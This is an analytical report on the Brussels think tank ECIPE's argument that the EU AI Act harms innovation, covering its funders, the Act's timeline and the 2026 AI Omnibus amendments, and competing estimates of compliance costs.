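# ECIPE's argument that the EU AI Act harms innovation and competitiveness

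## ECIPE, the AI Act and the dates of ECIPE's interventions

The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE) is a think tank in Brussels that works on trade and digital policy. Since 2022 its authors have made economic criticisms of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union law that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. They argue that paperwork, testing and audits make up less of the law's cost than the investment that firms withhold, the AI tools they adopt late or not at all, and the business they take outside Europe. They add that the EU legislated without estimating this larger part of the cost.

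ECIPE's texts on the AI Act span four years. Legislators added a chapter to the law in 2023 and amended it in July 2026, before its heaviest duties had begun to apply. A criticism from 2022 therefore addresses a different version of the law from one written in 2025, and it helps to know who wrote each text, when, and who funded it.

### ECIPE and its funders

Fredrik Erixon, a Swedish economist, founded ECIPE with Razeen Sally in 2006 and is still a director, according to *Fredrik Erixon*, a profile by the Sri Lankan think tank Advocata. He was previously chief economist of Timbro, a free-market think tank in Stockholm, and an analyst at JP Morgan, according to the Martens Centre's *Fredrik Erixon*. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, also a director, is a former trade diplomat who represented Sweden and the EU member states at the World Trade Organization and the United Nations, according to ECIPE's *Hosuk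 Lee-Makiyama*. He divides his time between ECIPE and the London School of Economics.

The EU's Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare themselves, contains little information about who funds ECIPE. ECIPE's entry has no spending figure, which think tanks no longer have to supply, according to LobbyFacts' *European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE)*. In *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that ECIPE's entry listed no members, although Microsoft's entry said it was a member of ECIPE. Google had also declared a membership, the news site The Register reported in 2015.

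ECIPE itself disclosed more in April 2022. In a footnote to *After the DMA, the DSA and the New AI regulation*, Erixon, Guinea and colleagues (2022) wrote that several firms "with an interest in digital regulations" fund ECIPE's work on the digital economy, "including" Amazon, Bertelsmann, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Rakuten, SAP and Siemens. They gave no amounts, and the word "including" means there may be other donors.

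According to a newer disclosure, from July 2025, an industry group called the Open Cloud Coalition commissioned Bauer, Dugo and Pandya (2025) to write *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice*. Google Cloud is among the coalition's first members, according to TechRadar's *Google backs new Open Cloud Coalition to lobby across Europe*. Microsoft alleged that Google would largely fund the group to attack Microsoft's cloud business, and the coalition replied that it is transparent about its members, according to DCD's *Microsoft accuses Google of conducting shadow campaigns*. Google and Microsoft, both on ECIPE's 2022 list, were thus at odds over the sponsor of an ECIPE study, so readers can't simply infer ECIPE's conclusions from a list of its donors.

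On the AI Act, however, the donors' interests probably do coincide. Most of the named firms build or sell AI, and lighter rules would save them money. That is a good reason to check ECIPE's figures and look for contrary studies it leaves out, but it does not show that any particular claim is false. The accuracy of a compliance cost estimate does not depend on who paid for it, and a former Timbro economist might well have opposed the Act without Google's funding. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank backed by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, went further and told researchers that equating funding with a lack of independence is "reductive". That reply, which appears in SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, is too generous, since sponsors can choose which think tanks they keep funding.

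### How the AI Act works

The original text of the AI Act bans the sale or use of eight categories of AI system in the EU, according to SAIG's timeline of the law. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for a low score.

The Act allows high-risk systems but attaches its heaviest duties to them. These systems could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act lists them in two annexes. Annex III covers stand-alone systems, for instance in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, cars and medical devices. The company that develops a high-risk system (the "provider") must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and demonstrate that it meets the requirements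 before selling it. The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") has fewer duties.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. Transparency duties apply across all these groups. For example, providers must make sure people know that a chatbot is a machine, and must mark AI-generated content.

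The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for new GPAI models from 2 August 2025. Under the original calendar, the transparency duties and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside products from 2 August 2027. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that all of the Act's rules were to be enforceable by that last date.

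### ECIPE's texts beside the law

When Erixon and colleagues published their paper on 28 April 2022, the Act was a year-old proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. They discussed it together with the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on online platforms, and summarised the AI rules as requirements for high-risk systems. The Act did not yet have a chapter on GPAI models, so the paper cannot be a criticism of the GPAI rules. Legislators added that chapter later and settled its final form in the trilogues, the closed negotiations between the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission that ran from June to December 2023.

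The ECIPE texts located on the Act were published before and after those trilogues. Erixon and Matthias Bauer, another ECIPE director, published a chapter in April 2024, after the political agreement was reached. *Empires of Exceptionalism* (Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, November 2024) compared the finished law with SB 1047, a failed AI bill in California.

Two briefs from 2025 cover the competitiveness of Europe's digital economy more broadly and discuss the AI Act only as part of a large body of digital law. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* (Guinea and Sharma, 2025) came out six days before the Act's first duties applied. *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth* (Guinea, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) followed in September, with a press release aimed at the Commission officials who were then preparing to simplify the EU's digital rules. The brief's index of how far firms have adopted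 digital technology runs from 2014 to 2021, the year the Commission first proposed the Act.

Erixon went furthest in a blog post that autumn, *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, whose full title proposes cancelling the Act and presenting a better regulation. He wrote it after mid-September 2025, because he discusses a newspaper interview from that time, and before 19 November, because he still expects the Commission to propose a delay. The interview was with Gabriele Mazzini, the former Commission official who led the drafting of the Act and now blames its faults chiefly on the hurried GPAI provisions. Erixon disagrees, finding problems in the Act's basic legal concepts as well. He also wrongly dates the ChatGPT launch that alarmed legislators to early 2024, after the trilogues had ended; OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

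Erixon returned to the subject in a column in April 2026, while Parliament and Council were negotiating the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. The table shows the full sequence, with the law in one column and ECIPE's interventions in the other.

| Date | The law | ECIPE |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| 28 April 2022 | | Erixon and colleagues, paper on three digital laws |
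| June to December 2023 | Trilogues on the Act | |
| April 2024 | | Bauer and Erixon, chapter |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| 5 November 2024 | | Lee-Makiyama and Lozano, brief on the Act and California |
| 27 January 2025 | | Guinea and Sharma, first competitiveness brief |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions apply | |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties start | |
| 9 September 2025 | | Guinea and colleagues, second competitiveness brief |
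| Between mid-September and 19 November 2025 | | Erixon, call to cancel the Act |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus | |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament settles its position; Omnibus trilogues start | |
| April 2026 | | Erixon, column |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the Omnibus | |
| 29 June 2026 | Council adopts the Omnibus | |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force | |
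| 2 August 2026 | Core transparency duties start | |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions apply | |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start | |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products start | |

The duties for high-risk systems did not apply when any of these texts appeared, and as of December 2026 they still do not. ECIPE's claims about the effects of those duties are therefore either forecasts or claims about firms that act in anticipation. A company worried about a rule may drop a product years before the rule takes effect, but the resulting loss is harder to measure than an audit fee and harder to attribute to one law.

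### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus arose from delays in preparing for the AI Act. Firms were to comply with the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the harmonised standards, the technical specifications for doing so, were late. Several member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than the Commission first expected.

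The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start once the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, asked for those dates to be fixed deadlines. Both dates are now in law, as European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* sets out. This delayed the rules by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve months for AI inside products.

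Legislators had to finish before 2 August 2026 for the delay to be of any use. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4 with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The Council adopted the text on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

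Fazlioglu lists other changes that make compliance easier: a softer duty on firms to train their staff in AI, more time to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content, and relief for small mid-caps, the companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises. Legislators also reduced the overlap between the Act and product safety law, which several business associations had complained about in March. The title of the final regulation, as given in the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), includes the EU's machinery regulation among the laws it amends, which the Commission's proposal did not.

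Some amendments are not deregulation. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers may now process sensitive personal data to detect bias in a wider range of systems, but only where strictly necessary.

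Much of the Act did not change. It still sorts AI systems by risk and keeps the older prohibitions. The core transparency duties started on 2 August 2026 as planned, which Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) stresses to companies that might relax their compliance efforts. Neither Niestadt's list of the proposed changes nor Fazlioglu's list of the final ones includes any cut to the duties of GPAI providers, so the part of the law that Mazzini most wanted to stop survived.

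The Commission made no separate impact assessment for the Omnibus, saying the amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that officials counted the savings to business but ignored the costs the changes might cause. Erixon and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the original Act in 2022, from the opposite political direction, arguing that officials had counted direct compliance costs and little else.

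No source found for this report credits ECIPE with any part of the Omnibus. Niestadt traces the proposal to consultations with business and the public, pressure from national leaders, and the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) that large technology companies influenced the proposal.

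The Omnibus also differs from what Erixon asked for, which was a review of all the EU rules that affect AI and data. He had called a pause "awkward", because a delay does not improve a law, and doubted that changing the AI Act alone would have much effect on the economy. The Commission has since begun something closer to his request, a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of its digital laws, and plans to adopt the results in early 2027.

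## ECIPE's case against the Act

ECIPE's authors had built up their argument over three years by the time Erixon asked for a joint review of the EU's digital laws. In 2022 they complained that the Commission had overlooked the largest costs of its new digital laws. In 2024 they asked whether AI needed a law of its own, and by autumn 2025 Erixon wanted the EU to cancel the Act. Their conclusions became bolder, but most of the economic reasoning comes from the 2022 paper.

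### The costs the Commission left out

Erixon and colleagues found that the Commission's impact assessments for the AI Act and the two platform laws covered only what firms would spend on compliance and administration. They considered dynamic costs larger. These are the losses that arise when firms react to a law by investing less, buying fewer services from outside or leaving a market. They compared these losses to the effects of an import tariff, where the importer pays the duty but the main damage comes from changes in how buyers and sellers behave.

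The Commission did consider changes in behaviour when it counted benefits. It expected the Act to increase trust in AI, which would lead more people to use it, and concluded that the gains would exceed the costs. Erixon and colleagues accept that this may be true and see good reasons to think the benefit is real. But they object that the Commission counted the reactions that help the economy and left out the ones that hurt it.

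To work out who would bear the missing costs, they use a model from trade theory. Every country has endowments, the resources its firms can draw on. Economists used to study mainly land, labour and capital, but in a digital economy endowments also include data, digital skills, research and software know-how. A country with plenty of one resource tends to specialise in activities that need it and gains an advantage in them. Those advantages shape what the country trades, where investors put their money and which new firms grow.

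A law can interfere at any of these points. Erixon and colleagues expect the strongest effects when it restricts endowments, because the damage then spreads to everything that depends on them. Suppose a rule makes it harder to train software on medical records. Software firms in a country with excellent records lose part of their head start, so they export less and attract fewer investors. The country's hospitals may hardly notice, since they can import software trained elsewhere. But the country's records stay underused, and some of its software firms may move abroad.

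Digital resources, such as a cloud provider's services and a car maker's research, are also worth more in combination. Companies usually combine them by doing business with each other, so a law that makes this riskier favours any company that already owns all the resources it needs. Erixon and colleagues apply this reasoning to the AI Act in a single passage. The Act makes market access depend on a system's risk category, and they expect firms to respond by keeping their data, models and development in-house and in one country.

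They don't work through an AI example, but a hypothetical firm of ten people that sells software for ranking job applicants can illustrate the argument. Hiring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the firm has the full set of provider duties. It designed the product, but it uses another company's language model and pays a contractor abroad to label the training data. Before selling the software, it must document how the system works and control the quality of the data. The two suppliers hold much of the information it needs, so the firm has to negotiate for access, check what it receives and ask again whenever the model changes.

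A large software group that trained its own model and labelled its own data already has these records. It can also spread the cost over more sales. If both companies spend the same amount on documentation, but the group has 2,000 customers and the small firm has 20, the small firm pays a hundred times as much per customer. The small firm might absorb the cost, sell itself to the group or give up on hiring software. If it gives up, it spends nothing on compliance, so the loss would not show up in a survey of compliance budgets.

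The final Act eases part of this problem. It requires providers of GPAI models to give information to the companies that build on them, according to Mazzini's slides *EU AI Act* (2025). That would help the small firm document its language model, although the firm would still have to read and check the material. Legislators added the GPAI chapter, which contains this duty, after the 2022 paper.

### Which countries would lose

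Erixon and colleagues expect size to matter for countries as well as for firms. They predict heavy losses for what they call the North: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden. These countries make and use a lot of digital technology, so they have more to lose from limits on data and software. All but the Netherlands have 57 to 90 data suppliers per 100,000 people, compared with an EU average of 42. They also have no large home market to fall back on. Their firms often specialise in one part of a product and depend on foreign partners for the rest, which is a handicap if regulation favours companies that do everything themselves.

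Central and eastern European countries are less advanced digitally, but they have many small, young firms, and some of them specialise in outsourced digital work. Erixon and colleagues fear that new rules would push some of these firms out of the market. France and Germany, which have bigger companies and use digital technology less intensively, might even gain as business moves towards large firms and large economies.

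The prediction for central and eastern Europe is weaker for AI than for online platforms. Erixon and colleagues rank three groups of countries on four criteria, according to how strongly restrictive rules would affect them. For online platforms, central and eastern Europe ranks above the large continental economies on all four criteria. For cloud computing, big data and AI, it ranks below them on two, and the North ranks first on all four. The region's expected losses therefore come more from the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act than from the AI Act.

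These rankings are judgements based on indicators such as research spending and the number of fast-growing firms. Erixon and colleagues call it obvious that dynamic costs exceed compliance costs, but they never estimate the dynamic costs. Their mechanism makes it likely that the Commission's total was too low, but it can't show by how much, or whether the costs outweigh the gains from greater trust.

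They also concede that sorting AI by risk "may be the right approach to regulating AI". In 2022 they suggested modest remedies: lighter rules and different taxes for small firms, lower corporate taxes in small economies, and reform of other business regulations.

Bauer and Erixon were more critical in their chapter for the Centre for European Perspective's *Improving Europe's Competitiveness* (2024), written before Parliament approved the Act. They warned that vague or strict rules would discourage investment, drive innovators abroad in a corporate "brain drain" and burden small firms most, leaving AI development to a few technology giants. They supported the brain drain claim with a survey of start-ups and a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company might leave Europe. This is weak evidence of what companies will do, because they have an interest in making such threats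 while legislators are still negotiating.

Bauer and Erixon also showed that, among the world's leading software and computer services companies, EU firms accounted for 4% of investment in 2022 and American firms for 76%. The EU share had fallen by more than half since 2013. But these figures end two years before the Act entered into force, so the gap predates it.

They mainly recommended a "risk-based" framework with strict controls for dangerous uses and few for the rest, a structure the Act already has. At this stage, their dispute with the EU was over how many uses should count as high-risk and how strictly to regulate them.

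### Whether AI needs a law of its own

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano start from the more basic objection that existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI. An insurer that discriminates by race breaks the law whether or not it uses an algorithm, and building a nuclear bomb is illegal with or without ChatGPT's help. They add that laws about conduct often stay relevant longer than laws about a particular technology, which soon go out of date. They would rather governments wait until AI matures before legislating and rely on guidelines in the meantime.

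The Act's history supports the point about ageing. The Commission's proposal classified AI systems mainly by their use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. According to Mazzini, the Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release. Legislators then had to add rules based on what a model can do. The Act's definition of AI could go out of date in the same way, perhaps by 2027, according to The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025).

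The claim that existing law is enough is harder to defend, and Lee-Makiyama and Lozano themselves give a reason to doubt it. They explain that discrimination law and its enforcement vary between member states, and that the EU's top court can't review purely national laws against the EU's charter of rights. They argue that the EU therefore needed a binding law to stop national governments from using AI for purposes such as social scoring.

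Older laws may also address only some of the dangers. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital and human rights groups, points out that the EU's machinery law deals with product safety. The law was not designed to deal with biased software or the surveillance of workers.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano also complain that the Act treats whole sectors as high-risk even where a system does no substantial harm. They overlook an exemption in the final text that lets a provider in a listed area avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that its own system poses no significant threat and registers that decision in a public database. *AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, calls this possibly the biggest loophole in the Act.

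#### The alleged motive

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano make a more serious accusation, that the EU's industrial planners wanted to slow AI development so that Europe could catch up with the United States and China. They call this motive "well-known" but cite no official or document for it. Later they argue that slower AI development would suit European multinationals, which rely on exports more than on productivity gains and invest late in new technology. The fact that these companies might benefit does not show that legislators intended to slow AI development.

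The plan would also have been strange. EU rules bind companies that do business in Europe. They would slow American and Chinese firms in their home markets only if those firms applied the rules worldwide or their governments copied them. Otherwise Europe would mostly hold itself back, as ECIPE's other authors predict. Officials can adopt bad plans, but an accusation like this needs evidence.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's account of the politics also has a problem with dates. They describe alarm about ChatGPT during the spring 2024 election campaigns, when candidates wanted to show voters that they had completed the Act, but negotiators had already announced a political agreement on 8 December 2023.

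They quote one motive that the EU stated openly, to prevent fragmentation of its market. They concede that delay might have led member states to write different AI rules, leaving companies to follow each set. They say France and Germany knew this burden from earlier laws. They also give a less flattering reason, which is that a common law stops countries such as Ireland, Sweden and Estonia from attracting investment with more flexible rules.

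This concession means that ECIPE needs to compare the Act's costs with those of the alternative. If that alternative was a patchwork of national laws, some of the compliance costs and lost investment would have arisen anyway. None of the ECIPE texts from 2022 to 2025 estimates what the patchwork would have cost.

#### Was it the only binding AI law?

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano incorrectly wrote in November 2024 that the Act was still the only law in the world to regulate AI through binding rules. China had had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022, on synthetic media since January 2023 and on public generative AI services since August 2023. In a footnote about governments that preferred to wait, they cite India, Australia and the United States but leave out China.

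A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend, because China had separate regulations for particular kinds of AI, while the EU had a single statute for AI across the economy. About seven weeks after the brief appeared, South Korea's parliament also passed a broad AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

ECIPE's authors argue that Europe is holding itself back against rivals, including China. Bauer and Erixon suggested that China might choose rules that encourage experimentation, but Mazzini told Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that China oversees some areas strictly while actively supporting its AI industry. Binding rules alone therefore don't set Europe apart from its competitors. The content of the rules and the support that governments offer alongside them may matter more.

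### Cancelling the Act

By September 2025, the debate in Brussels had turned to whether to pause the Act. Draghi called it a "source of uncertainty" (Nugent 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). Erixon saw two reasonable arguments for waiting. The first was that many companies did not understand what the Act required of them, and a company that can't tell whether its product will be legal may not develop it. The second was that a pause might signal to investors that Europe wanted their business.

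He still rejected the idea, arguing that a delay of one or two years would be too short for Europe to catch up in AI and would leave every faulty rule in place. This objection fits the Omnibus, which sets fixed new dates, better than Draghi's proposal. Draghi wanted to suspend the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. Such a pause could lead to a better law if officials used the time to gather evidence.

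Erixon started from Mazzini's statement to the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that the EU should stop the Act or change it substantially. In the passages that Silicon Continent quotes, Mazzini doubts whether the EU should regulate AI as a technology at all and says it should have closed specific legal gaps instead. According to TVBS News, he also said that the chapter on general-purpose AI would never have existed without ChatGPT.

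Silicon Continent agrees with Erixon that the GPAI chapter is not the only problem. The high-risk categories predate ChatGPT, so they and the complicated system of supervision can't be the result of a rush to respond to it. Mazzini's criticism is broader than Erixon suggests. In his slides, from three weeks before the newspaper interview, he also objects to added prohibitions, a longer list of high-risk uses and heavier duties for deployers. He counts 144 pages of law and more than 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission. Its guidelines on the prohibitions alone run to 135 pages.

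Mazzini does not oppose every part of the Act, however. He told Spence that it is reasonable to treat hiring software as high-risk, since such systems have shown bias. He objected to the ban Parliament added on emotion recognition in schools, because he thought well-designed safeguards would be enough. He also warned that compliance costs could be prohibitive for start-ups, but he gave no figures. He knows better than almost anyone how the Act became so complicated, but his opinion on its economic effects needs the same evidence as ECIPE's.

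#### Erixon's hunch

Erixon wants the EU to review every law that affects AI and data, because these laws work in combination. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, limits the data that developers can use for training. He adds that the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act have already been cited as reasons for keeping new AI services out of Europe. He complains that the analyses behind the AI Act contained very little about such interactions. A year earlier, however, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano had credited the Act with a review of existing regulations that California's bill lacked.

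Erixon, who wants to cancel the AI Act, ends with a "hunch" that delaying or reforming the Act alone would do little for technology or the economy. This is awkward for his position, because if changing the Act would achieve little, the Act on its own is probably not doing great economic harm.

He could answer that several laws may each be enough to deter the same company. Suppose either the GDPR or the AI Act alone would keep a firm out of Europe. Repealing only one would change nothing, but reforming both might bring the firm back. But then nobody can attribute the whole loss to the AI Act. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's examples of withheld products also involve other laws. Meta kept an advanced model out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulators and difficulties with the GDPR, and Apple delayed its AI features over the Digital Markets Act.

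### Two objections to simplification

Civil society groups reject the idea that fewer duties make a better law. EDRi and its partners argue that the Omnibus weakened safeguards before they had started to apply, so nobody had a chance to test them. Cancelling the Act would remove the safeguards altogether. ECIPE could reply that waiting for a test also has drawbacks, because firms make investment decisions years in advance. Neither side has evidence of how the high-risk rules work in practice.

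The groups also identify a perverse incentive to release systems early. A stand-alone high-risk system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 may be exempt from most of the high-risk duties unless its provider later modifies it substantially. ECNL expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before that date. It is uncertain how many will do so, but this is the groups' firmest point because the incentive follows directly from the law.

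EDRi and its partners deny that the Omnibus simplified anything. It moved AI in machinery to a separate set of rules and made companies more dependent on standards that don't exist yet. Like Erixon, the groups think a delay leaves companies uncertain. They would have solved that uncertainty with earlier guidance and better-resourced authorities.

Some critics of the Act are just as disappointed, but because they think the Omnibus changes too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU overregulates AI and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gained time, much as Erixon had predicted of a pause. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups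 thought it went too far.

The two camps will argue again over the Commission's digital fitness check. EDRi and its partners already fear that companies will use the review to attack obligations they dislike.

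## What compliance is estimated to cost

ECIPE's authors call compliance the smaller part of the AI Act's cost, but most of the euro figures in the debate are estimates of compliance costs. None of the prominent estimates is ECIPE's, and ECIPE does not appear to have published a euro estimate for the AI Act alone. In 2022 Erixon and colleagues described the likely effects and ranked groups of countries, but gave no euro figures for either. In *New regulations in Europe's digital economy*, a study for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, Bauer, Erixon and colleagues (2023) complained that the Commission's impact assessments found "remarkably low" administrative costs. Their own analysis was mainly qualitative. They promised a second study with figures on trade flows, but it is unclear whether it appeared.

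In January 2025 Guinea and Sharma attributed the lack of figures to the Act being too recent for empirical evidence. They cited another researcher's projection of €43 billion to €71 billion a year, but it covers the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. They also cited the European Tech Alliance, whose member companies estimate that compliance may take up 30% of their resources. Guinea and colleagues later cited a survey by Amazon, one of ECIPE's funders, which put compliance at 40% of European firms' IT budgets. Both percentages cover regulation in general, so neither can be used to estimate the cost of complying with the AI Act.

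### ECIPE's index of digital adoption

ECIPE's own numbers are in the second 2025 brief, *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*. Guinea and colleagues built a Technology Readiness Index from Eurostat surveys of six technologies: online advertising, cloud computing, customer-management software, software for running a firm's core operations, electronic invoicing, and automated links with suppliers or customers. For each sector and country, they averaged the shares of firms using each technology, then averaged the results over 2014 to 2021. Finland scores highest at 50.9% and Romania lowest at 15.5%. AI is not one of the six technologies, but the index correlates strongly with an International Monetary Fund index of countries' readiness for AI.

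The study measures regulation with two OECD indices, both running from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). One covers barriers to trade in services, such as limits on foreign investment or on professionals who work across borders. The other covers barriers to digital trade, such as rules that data must stay in the country. Countries with higher barriers tend to use less digital technology. Denmark and Finland have low barriers and high adoption, while Greece and Poland have the reverse. But Denmark is also much richer than Greece, and wealth could explain part of the difference in adoption.

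The brief's headline result comes from a regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to several others. Guinea and colleagues multiplied the score for services barriers by the adoption score and compared this combined score with each sector's value added, which is its output minus the inputs it buys. A 10% increase in the combined score is associated with a 1.3% fall in value added. They calculated the 1.3% by multiplying the regression coefficient, -0.023, by 0.57, which is 10% of the average combined score.

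The brief's rounded coefficients imply that one extra point on the adoption index goes with about 0.3% more value added where the barrier score is 0.1, and almost no more where it is 0.2. Digital tools therefore seem to add less value in sectors with more restricted trade. The brief's summary makes a different claim, that regulation "depresses digital adoption". The evidence for that claim is the simpler comparison of countries and sectors.

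The result is also statistically weak. It is significant at the customary 5% level for turnover, only at the looser 10% level for value added, and at neither level for labour productivity. When Guinea and colleagues used the index of digital barriers instead, they found no statistically significant relationship with any of the three. They concluded that removing digital barriers alone would have a limited impact if the broader barriers to services stayed in place, which is awkward for ECIPE's case against the EU's digital laws.

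Guinea and colleagues did not include the AI Act among the barriers they measured. Their data end in 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, so it cannot have held back the software purchases in the dataset. They acknowledge in a footnote that the Act is hard to fit into the OECD's indices, and suggest that the digital index may therefore understate how restrictive Europe is, which may be true of later years.

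The regression can't establish cause, even for the barriers it includes. It controls for lasting differences between sectors in each country, and for shocks that hit a whole country or sector in a given year, which makes it more informative than a comparison of Denmark with Greece. But a growing industry has more money to spend on software, so higher value added may lead to higher adoption. A government might also open a sector to competition and subsidise it in the same year. In their annex, Guinea and colleagues describe the estimates as "robust correlations rather than causal relationships", which is fairer than the description in their summary.

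### Where the €31 billion comes from

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost comes from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. Mueller (2021) calculated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. In a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. He added that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

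Mueller took his main input from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to support the Commission's impact assessment. The study estimated that compliance would add 17% to a firm's spending on an AI system. CEPS responded in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused this number. It inferred that he had applied the 17% to all expected AI investment in Europe, whereas most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The study had assumed these were 10% of all AI systems, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

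Mueller had also counted entire sectors as high-risk, about 35% of sectors by value. CEPS pointed out that the proposal listed particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, so a school's timetable software would not count as high-risk.

The Commission also called the €31 billion estimate "flawed", but the Center for Data Innovation stood by it, according to Tech Monitor. CEPS has the better argument about the calculation, because a cost that only some systems incur can't be applied to all of them. But CEPS was defending its own study, and it conceded that other researchers could reasonably dispute the 10% assumption.

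### How much AI is high-risk?

The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If €10.9 billion a year is 17% of all AI spending, total spending is about €64 billion. If 10% of that goes to high-risk systems, the 17% applies to €6.4 billion, and compliance costs about €1.1 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they keep Mueller's implied spending and assume that high-risk systems cost as much as other systems on average.

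| High-risk share of AI spending | Basis for the share | Compliance cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Commission, low end | €0.5 billion |
| 10% | CEPS | €1.1 billion |
| 15% | Commission, high end | €1.6 billion |
| 33% | Start-up survey, low end | €3.6 billion |
| 50% | Start-up survey, high end | €5.5 billion |
| 100% | Implied by Mueller's total | €10.9 billion |

The shares of 33% and 50% come from a survey of 113 AI start-ups in the EU, which the German AI association, KI Bundesverband, published in support of changes to the Act. The start-ups' answers suggested that a third to a half of their systems would be high-risk. If that were true of the whole market, the cost would be several times the Commission's estimate.

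But start-ups are a small part of the market, as the association admits, and they may build more products for hiring, health or education than other firms. Respondents also had a reason to give pessimistic answers, since they wanted legislators to change the law. The final Act lets some providers in the listed areas avoid the high-risk duties, which should lower the share of systems that count as high-risk. The Commission's range may still be too low, but the survey is not good evidence that half of Europe's AI is high-risk.

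A second correction lowers every row of the table. The 17% applies in full only to a company that does none of the required work already. Many companies test their software's accuracy before they sell it and would do so without the Act, so an estimate of the Act's cost should count only the work firms do because of the law. If firms were already doing half of the work, the €1.1 billion would fall to about €0.5 billion. The true proportion is uncertain and surely varies, since a maker of medical devices has years of experience with safety paperwork and a new software company may have none.

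### What one firm would pay

The €400,000 figure for a smaller firm has a similar origin. CEPS had estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the procedures it uses to check and document its work, and another €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suspects that Mueller added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. A company pays the full set-up cost only if it has no such system, and it can reuse the system for its next product. CEPS nevertheless calls these costs "relevant", especially for small and medium-sized firms.

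Other estimates also depend heavily on the method. A study summarised on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform modelled the costs of the same small or medium-sized firm in several ways. Scaling costs to the market value of AI gave about €4 million, while adding up the cost of developing the software and the work needed to comply gave €301,200. Help from EU-backed innovation hubs and testing facilities reduced the second estimate to €229,444.

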